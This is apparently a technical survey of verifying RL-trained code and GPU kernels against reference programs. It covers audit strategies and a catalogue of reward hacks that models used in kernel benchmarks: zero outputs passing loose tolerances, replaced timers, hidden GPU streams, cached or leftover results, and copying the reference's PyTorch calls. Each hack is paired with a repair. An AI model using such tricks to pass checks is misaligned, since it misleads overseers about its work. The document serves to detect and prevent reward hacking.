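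For whole applications, starting them and restoring their data may take most of the time. If that took ten seconds per input, 100 inputs for each of 256 rollouts would occupy 64 processors for more than an hour. The harness could instead start each application once and send it a long series of random actions, but one early mismatch could then make all the later outputs differ.

Fewer, longer checks are practical because rollouts are slow. *Dockerless* (2026) measures three ways of scoring repairs to codebases, including running the tests. Writing a repair took an average of 2,308 seconds, and scoring it took between 41 and 180 seconds depending on the method. A three-minute comparison would add little time to a rollout. The larger burden is probably writing a generator of realistic actions and a comparator for everything the application can change.

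### Storing outputs and stopping early

A harness can store the reference's outputs and replace the inputs on a schedule. If it replaces them on every fifth visit to a task, it runs the reference 80% less often. That would save 64 of the 1,360 processor-seconds in the worked example, but about 66,000 of the 82,000 for the subset reference. Between replacements, the inputs have the same weaknesses as any fixed list, and the harness has to protect the stored answers for longer.

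Stopping at the first mismatch saves time on the candidates, and DIFUZZI offers it as an option. If a program is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the expected number of runs out of n is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

With n = 100, a program that is wrong on 10% of inputs needs about ten runs. The gcd program that fails on 0.4% of inputs needs about 83, and a correct program needs all 100. The saving is greatest when most candidates are wrong on many inputs, as they often are early in training.

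Early stopping also saves processor time on programs that never finish. Li, Liu and colleagues set the time limit for each problem at three times the running time of its standard solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. If even the 10-second limit applied to each input separately, a program stuck in an endless loop could use 1,000 processor-seconds on 100 inputs, almost as much as all 256 candidates in the worked example. Stopping after the first timeout would reduce this to 10 processor-seconds.

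The harness can no longer measure what share of inputs the candidate would have got right, which partial credit requires. It also loses the full pattern of mismatches, which can show that the reference is at fault.

### Auditing only where hacks would pay

A developer can also run a lightweight check on every rollout and a more resource-intensive one on only some of those that pass. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO's advantage calculation to decide which passing rollouts to audit. A hack gains most when few other rollouts in its group pass, so audits are most useful in groups with few passes. In a group of 16, a hack that is the only rollout to pass has 15 times the advantage of a hack that is one of 15 passes.

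The method sorts the groups by number of passes and audits every passing rollout in the lowest groups first, until it has checked a set share of all the passes in the batch. If a pass receives a reward of *a* and a failure receives *b*, a caught hack receives 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. The hack receives less than *b* because otherwise a group whose passes were all hacks would have equal rewards, and the policy would learn nothing from it. With 2*b* − *a*, every advantage in such a group changes sign, and training pushes the policy away from the hack.

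Li, Wang and colleagues tested the method on programming puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter model that was already hacking in about a quarter of its rollouts. The audits covered a third of the passes. The table shows the share of rollouts that contained hacks during the last ten of 40 training steps, across three runs of each method that used audits.

| Which passes the strong verifier checked | Hacking in the last ten steps |
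|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | near 0% |

The last method needed about half as many audits as the random ones, because the budget was a share of the passes and there were fewer passes once hacking stopped. In *Countdown-Code*, it stayed within about two percentage points of a full audit on held-out problems with 28% as many checks. Lu and colleagues tried it in their own environments, where 12,160 audits over 40,960 rollouts kept hacking at 0.17%.

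With an audit budget of 10% of the passes, hacking remained at 40% and 45% in two runs, while a budget of 20% suppressed it. When caught hacks received only b, auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than auditing random groups. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that auditing only part of a group adds noise, because which of several similar hacks gets penalised depends on chance. Using separate random inputs for each rollout adds the same kind of noise.

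In the worked example, five fixed tests could serve as the quick check and the reference comparison as the audit. If half of the rollouts passed the fixed tests and the harness audited a third of those, the step would take at most about 355 processor-seconds instead of 1,360. On 64 processors, that saves about 16 seconds, which hardly justifies the added complexity. The method makes more sense for a slow reference or a whole application, but in both of Li, Wang and colleagues' environments the strong verifier needed little compute, and they didn't test a compute-heavy or unreliable one.

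Wrong programs in groups with many passes can still earn the reward, so the method suppresses habitual hacking but does not check every program. It also makes a faulty reference more harmful. On a hard task, the only rollout to pass may be the only correct one. The harness would audit that rollout early, and if the reference were wrong, the correct program would receive a lower reward than the failed programs in its group.

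## How programs pass a comparison without doing the work

Kernel writing is the best test of reference comparison so far, because its benchmarks and training systems have compared outputs with a trusted program's on random inputs from the start. Reward hacking has persisted despite these checks. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents speed up the reference program for each problem in *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel problems drawn from 124 AI models. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking.

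They sort the exploits into three groups: running work in parallel where the timer doesn't measure it, storing results between runs, and tampering with the scoring environment.

| Exploit | Family | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers | Environment | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | Environment | 134 | 3.3% |
| Putting work in a queue that the timer ignores | Parallel work | 100 | 2.5% |
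| Returning stored results | Stored results | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others | Parallel work, stored results | 29 | 0.7% |

These counts omit anything the checks missed and may include some legitimate kernels. Every exploit relies on an assumption made by the harness's developers, and the easiest way to judge a repair is to ask which assumption failed.

### Outputs are large enough for the tolerance to work

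KernelBench accepts a candidate's value ŷ in place of the correct value y if

$$|\hat{y} - y| \le t + t\,|\hat{y}|$$

where t is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. If every correct value is smaller than t, a program can return nothing but zeros and pass. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, checked 60 of KernelBench's single-operation problems. Zeros passed on four of them with 16-bit numbers and on two with 32-bit numbers.

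One of the four is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row in this task has 393,216 numbers, so an average share is about 0.0000025, about four thousand times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance. Two of the kernels that Agarwal and colleagues had generated passed without computing the function. One cut each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each separately, so its rows added up to 384. It scored 1.74 times the baseline speed, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283 times the baseline speed. The team looked into it only because no kernel could move that much data so quickly.

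Fresh random inputs can't expose either kernel, because the shares are tiny for almost any row of that length. KernelBench's source code check also missed them, because it looks for calls to existing library routines and they make none. The kernel that worked in pieces may be an honest mistake, since processing a long row in blocks is normal practice, but the reward would still reinforce it in training.

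The repair is to measure the error against the size of the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues use the relative error

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares, and reject a kernel if e is 2% or more.

Suppose the correct output is (0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.004), for which the double bars give 0.005. A kernel that returns four zeros is off by at most 0.004, so it passes a check with an absolute tolerance of 0.01. Its relative error is 0.005/0.005, or 100%, so the new check rejects it. A kernel that gets the first three numbers right and returns 0.00403 for the last has a relative error of 0.00003/0.005, or 0.6%, and passes. Multiplying all the numbers by a thousand would change neither percentage. The softmax kernel that worked in pieces returned values about 384 times too large, a relative error of roughly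 38,000%.

A single error figure for the whole array can stay low even when some values are wrong. If all the correct values are equal, a kernel can leave out 0.04% of them before the relative error reaches 2%. In the softmax task, that would be about 640,000 of 1.6 billion outputs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also require the largest single error to stay below 5% of the largest correct value, which catches even one missing value when all the correct values are equal. Errors in small values can still pass both checks if the array also contains a few very large values.

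They add two more tests, one that counts how much of the output the kernel has written and one that checks known properties, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. They say any one of their proposed checks catches both bad kernels. That seems doubtful for the count, because the kernel that worked in pieces presumably filled its whole output.

SOL-ExecBench sets a separate tolerance for each workload. For ordinary number formats, its developers run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measure how much tolerance the results need, and add a 25% margin. The harness also rejects an all-zero output when the reference's output isn't trivial. That rule would still pass the softmax kernel that worked in pieces, whereas a calibrated tolerance should reject both that kernel and the all-zero output.

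A developer can also change the task to produce larger outputs. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 kernel tasks for recommender systems. In their first draft, the largest output of one task was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance. After they rescaled the starting values, the largest output in every task was at least 38 times the tolerance.

Stricter checks can fail correct programs. When a task includes random weights, both programs have to start from the same weights. The team at first forgot this, and three correct kernels appeared to be off by 140%. They recommend running a hand-written kernel known to be correct through the whole harness. This check revealed four of the ten measurement mistakes they made during the project.

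The most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench also depends on the tolerance. Agents did 32-bit calculations with 16-bit numbers, which is faster, and converted the results back. A common 16-bit format has a rounding error of at most about 0.05% per number, so a 2% limit on relative error would usually accept the results. The limit has to suit the number format the task requires. Lin and colleagues tightened their tolerances and now allow the lower precision if the result still meets them. This is sensible, because a faster kernel that is accurate enough for its users is an improvement.

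### Trusted code decides whether outputs match

Python objects that define their own equality can fool a comparator. Agents in SOL-ExecBench instead returned such objects to delay the calculation until the comparator examined them, after the timer had stopped. The values were correct, but the kernel seemed to take almost no time. The harness now accepts only PyTorch's ordinary array type.

Another 134 submissions replaced the functions that measure time. The same technique would work on a comparison function if the candidate could access it. Lin and colleagues check before and after each run that certain critical functions are still at their original memory addresses. This protects only the functions on their list, whereas running the comparator in a separate process protects all of its functions.

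Timing is harder to isolate from the candidate program. A kernel may finish in a fraction of a millisecond, and a clock in another process would also measure the time the two processes take to communicate. When the reward depends on speed and not only on correctness, the harness may therefore have to keep some of its timing code in the candidate's process and protect each part separately.

### Each run computes its result afresh

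A single timing is unreliable, so harnesses run a kernel many times. SOL-ExecBench uses 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed ones, and repeats the series three times. If the input stays the same, a program can do the calculation once, during the correctness check, and return the stored result in later runs. The harness detected 67 submissions that did this. A few others stopped calculating after passing the check.

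Lin and colleagues copy the input to a slightly different place in memory before each run, so that a program can't recognise it by its address. A program could still recognise the input by its values, and for such cases they rely on a language model to read the source code. Reading the source has limits too, because some submissions contained ready-made machine code disguised as text. A more general fix is to draw new values for every timed run and check the output of a few runs chosen at random, since no stored result would then be right, however the program had stored it.

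A program can also pass because the reference's answers were accidentally left in memory. *Kevin* describes a fault in KernelBench's harness, which ran the reference immediately before the candidate. The candidate could receive the same memory for its output, with the reference's answers still in it, so a kernel that calculated only part of the output would appear to have calculated all of it. Unlike o3, which searched the scorer's memory for the answer, such a kernel could benefit without searching. *Kevin* avoids the fault by running the candidate first. Overwriting the output memory with meaningless values before each run would also prevent it.

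### Inputs stay unchanged

Running the candidate first is safe only if each program has its own copy of the input. If they share one, a candidate that changes the input also changes what the reference computes on. For example, ReLU maps zero to zero, so a kernel that set the input to zeros and returned zeros would match the reference.

Legitimate programs can cause the same problem, because engineers often save memory by overwriting the input with the result. Giving every run a new copy of the input, as SOL-ExecBench does, prevents this whatever the candidate does to its copy. A harness that sends inputs to separate processes as plain data already makes such copies.

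### The timer sees all the work

A program that uses a graphics processor puts work into a queue, called a stream, and can carry on before the work is finished. SOL-ExecBench's timer measures the work in the default stream. In 100 submissions, the agent put work in another stream, and a few used extra program threads instead. One submission recorded a series of operations to replay later, but its own kernel was missing from the recording. The first pass gave the right answer, but the timed replays did nothing. That could have been a programming mistake, but the harness would have rewarded it as a huge speedup.

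The harness now counts the threads, forbids additional streams, and waits for all outstanding work to finish before it accepts a measurement. Waiting is the general fix because it covers the work wherever the program has put it.

The ban on streams also affects legitimate kernels, some of which run faster with several streams. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that under the ban a submission may be unable to reproduce the compiled PyTorch program it has to beat, but they accept this because large language-model kernels gain little from extra streams. Their harness also keeps PyTorch's standard memory allocator, which keeps memory reserved after PyTorch has finished using it. This puts kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on problems that need more than half of the processor's memory.

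A harness can also catch impossible timings without knowing how the program produced them. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

Agarwal and colleagues investigate any kernel that seems to run faster than their processor could read and write the task's data. The softmax task, for example, has to read about 1.6 billion two-byte numbers and write as many, or 6.4 gigabytes in all. At the 1.5 terabytes per second they consider achievable, this takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.

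This check covers every exploit that produces an extreme speedup, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It won't catch a trick that makes a 20-millisecond kernel appear to take 10. It can also raise false alarms, because the calculation uses only the sizes of the arrays, and a kernel may legitimately save work when many of the values are repeated.

Systems that reward speed often cap the bonus, mainly to keep training stable. *Kevin* gives a correct kernel a reward of 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch, with no cap. If one kernel in a group of 16 were measured at 283 times PyTorch's speed, its advantage would be about +3.9. The group's standard deviation would be so large that the advantages of a correct kernel as fast as PyTorch and a kernel that didn't run would differ by only about 0.02. A cap keeps one false measurement from hiding the differences among the other rollouts, but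 the hack still gets the highest reward in the group.

### The candidate does its own calculation

In most kernel tasks the policy can read the reference, so the easiest way to match it is to call the same PyTorch routines. No check of the outputs can detect this.

In early experiments for *Kevin*, a 7-billion-parameter model often passed the comparison without writing a working kernel. It copied the PyTorch reference, inherited its code, or wrote a faulty kernel that fell back on PyTorch when it failed. The reward formula favoured copying. A copy runs at PyTorch's speed and earns a reward of 1.3, while a correct kernel at half that speed earns 0.8, so a genuine kernel earns more than a copy only if it is faster than PyTorch. When no genuine kernel in a group worked, only the copies earned any reward.

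The developers switched to a stronger starting model with 32 billion parameters, which could solve more tasks without cheating. They also gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's neural-network functions, code for catching errors, or Python's `pass` statement, which the model had used to inherit the reference's code. Each rule targets one exploit, but the rules can also reject legitimate programs, because catching errors and writing `pass` are both normal in Python. *Kevin* gives examples of the hacks but not how often they occurred, so it doesn't show how well the rules worked.

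*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts inflate results. Its verifier checks that a program contains a Triton kernel and calls it, looks for PyTorch routines that do the main calculation, and uses a language model to judge whether the kernel does what the task requires. The table shows the share of KernelBench tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts, with and without these checks.

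| Model | Single operations, no checks | Single operations, with checks | Short chains, no checks | Short chains, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton, an earlier model | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 54% | 67% | 13% |
| After reinforcement learning with the checks | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

AutoTriton's developers trained it by reinforcement learning with a much simpler rule, which required only that a Triton kernel be present. On short chains of operations, almost all of its correct programs relied on PyTorch.

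The results for the new model are less clear. On single operations, only three points of its score depended on shortcuts. On short chains of operations, 54 points did, both before and after reinforcement learning. Honest solutions became more common, but the number of tasks the model could pass only with a shortcut did not change. This may be because the training tasks were all single operations. In another version, which was first trained to imitate a different model, the figure was only 12 points before reinforcement learning and seven after. Woo and colleagues don't report a training run without the checks. They also used the same checks to evaluate the result, so any shortcut that the checks miss is counted as honest work.

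The harness in *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) records which Triton kernels actually run and treats a program as incorrect if none do. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of hacks on short chains fell from about 20% to about 3% during training. In a separate experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained without this check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while one trained with it kept improving and ended with a higher score. This is the best evidence from kernel training that closing a loophole makes the model better at the task, although both runs were scored with the same check that was used to train the better one.

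Recording what runs is more reliable than searching the source code, but a policy can satisfy the check with a trivial kernel. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. Its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the processor's running time. Liu, Xu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation and don't count it as hacking. To discourage it, they measure the time that the model's own kernels take, as a share of the total. The reward for a correct program is

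$$R = 1 + \min(v, 3) + \frac{T_{\text{own}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

where v is the speed relative to PyTorch. The lazy program earns about 2.0 if it is no faster than PyTorch. A program that runs 1.2 times as fast and does 86% of the work in its own kernels earns about 3.1, compared with 2.2 if the formula had no third term. The training also discards most attempts in which the share is below about a third. With both changes, more of the kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, which stabilising the training by itself had not achieved.

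A policy might try to raise the third term by making its own kernels slower. Suppose the reference takes time 1, the policy's kernels take a, and the remaining PyTorch code takes b. As long as the cap on speed doesn't apply, the last two terms add up to

$$\frac{1+a}{a+b}$$

and this falls as a grows, provided b is less than 1. Slowing down therefore doesn't pay unless the remaining PyTorch code is slower than the whole reference. Above the cap it does pay, because a program that is five times as fast as PyTorch could waste time until it was only three times as fast and lose nothing. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that speedups above three are uncommon for current models on these tasks.

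The three projects also define shortcuts differently. One of the good programs in *DR. KERNEL* leaves a convolution to PyTorch's heavily optimised version and combines the other operations into its own kernels, as an engineer might well do. The rules in *Kevin* would give that program no reward if it called PyTorch's convolution function. The task statement has to specify which routines are forbidden, because comparing outputs can't determine what counts as a shortcut.

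### Hacks that earn correctness and hacks that earn speed

Different exploits matter in different environments. Some let a wrong or copied program count as correct, and others make a correct program look faster than it is.

| Assumption that failed | What the exploit can earn | General repair | Repair for one exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs are large compared with the tolerance | Correctness, and speed from skipped work | Relative error, or a tolerance calibrated for each task | Reject all-zero outputs |
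| Trusted code judges equality | Correctness or speed | Plain data, compared in a separate process | Check the addresses of listed functions |
| Each run computes afresh | Mostly speed, but correctness if old answers remain in memory | New values for each run, cleared output memory | Move the input to a new address |
| Inputs stay unchanged | Correctness | A new copy for each run | None needed |
| The timer sees all the work | Speed | Wait for all work to finish, check against the hardware limit | Ban extra streams |
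| The candidate does its own calculation | Correctness | Measure which code does the work | Ban particular words or functions |

Every type of exploit that Lin and colleagues counted is a way of gaining speed, probably because of their set-up. They allowed the agents to use PyTorch, so an agent could always produce a correct program by copying the reference, and could compete only on speed. In an environment that doesn't reward speed, a policy would gain nothing by falsifying the timing or lowering the precision, so the 14.5% figure is weak evidence of how often hacking would occur there.

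For ordinary functions with a hidden reference, most exploits that pass the comparison have general and fairly simple fixes. Calling an existing routine is usually not an exploit. Most users would want a date parser to use a good library, and one that does deserves the reward unless the task forbids the library. Kernel writing is unusual because its purpose is to replace the routines that the reference calls.

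### Measuring inside a real application

A harness can run the kernel in the software that will use it, instead of closing loopholes one at a time. The 31 tasks that Huang and colleagues took from AI frameworks include, where possible, two tests of this kind. One checks whether an AI model that uses the new kernel is as accurate as before, and the other measures the speed of the whole system. On average, current language models completed 18.71% of the tasks, preserved accuracy in 47.65% of cases and left the overall speed about the same.

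Huang and colleagues argue that a program can hardly speed up the whole system without doing something useful. They don't measure hacking, but the argument is convincing for several of the exploits. Stored results are useless when the inputs keep changing. Work that a program hides from the timer still has to finish before the next operation can use the result. The softmax kernel whose output rows added up to 384 would probably ruin the accuracy of any model that used it.

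Other exploits would still work. A program that runs in the same process as the clock can interfere with it, and an accuracy test may miss a slight loss of precision. A kernel that calls PyTorch's own routines would pass the accuracy test, though it would gain no speed.

Measuring the whole system also weakens the reward for honest work. If an operation takes up a share s of the running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the whole system saves

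$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

of its running time. For an operation that takes up 3% of the time, a kernel with a false speedup of 283 could save at most 3%, which makes hacking much less attractive. But the median honest speedup that Agarwal and colleagues verified on KernelBench was 1.235, and it would save only about 0.6%, which a noisy measurement could easily hide. In the language models they profiled, all the operations that a generated kernel might improve took up only 9% to 17% of the running time together, compared with 58% in a recommender system. For most kernels, a test in the full application would therefore work better as an occasional audit of the fastest programs than as the reward for every rollout.
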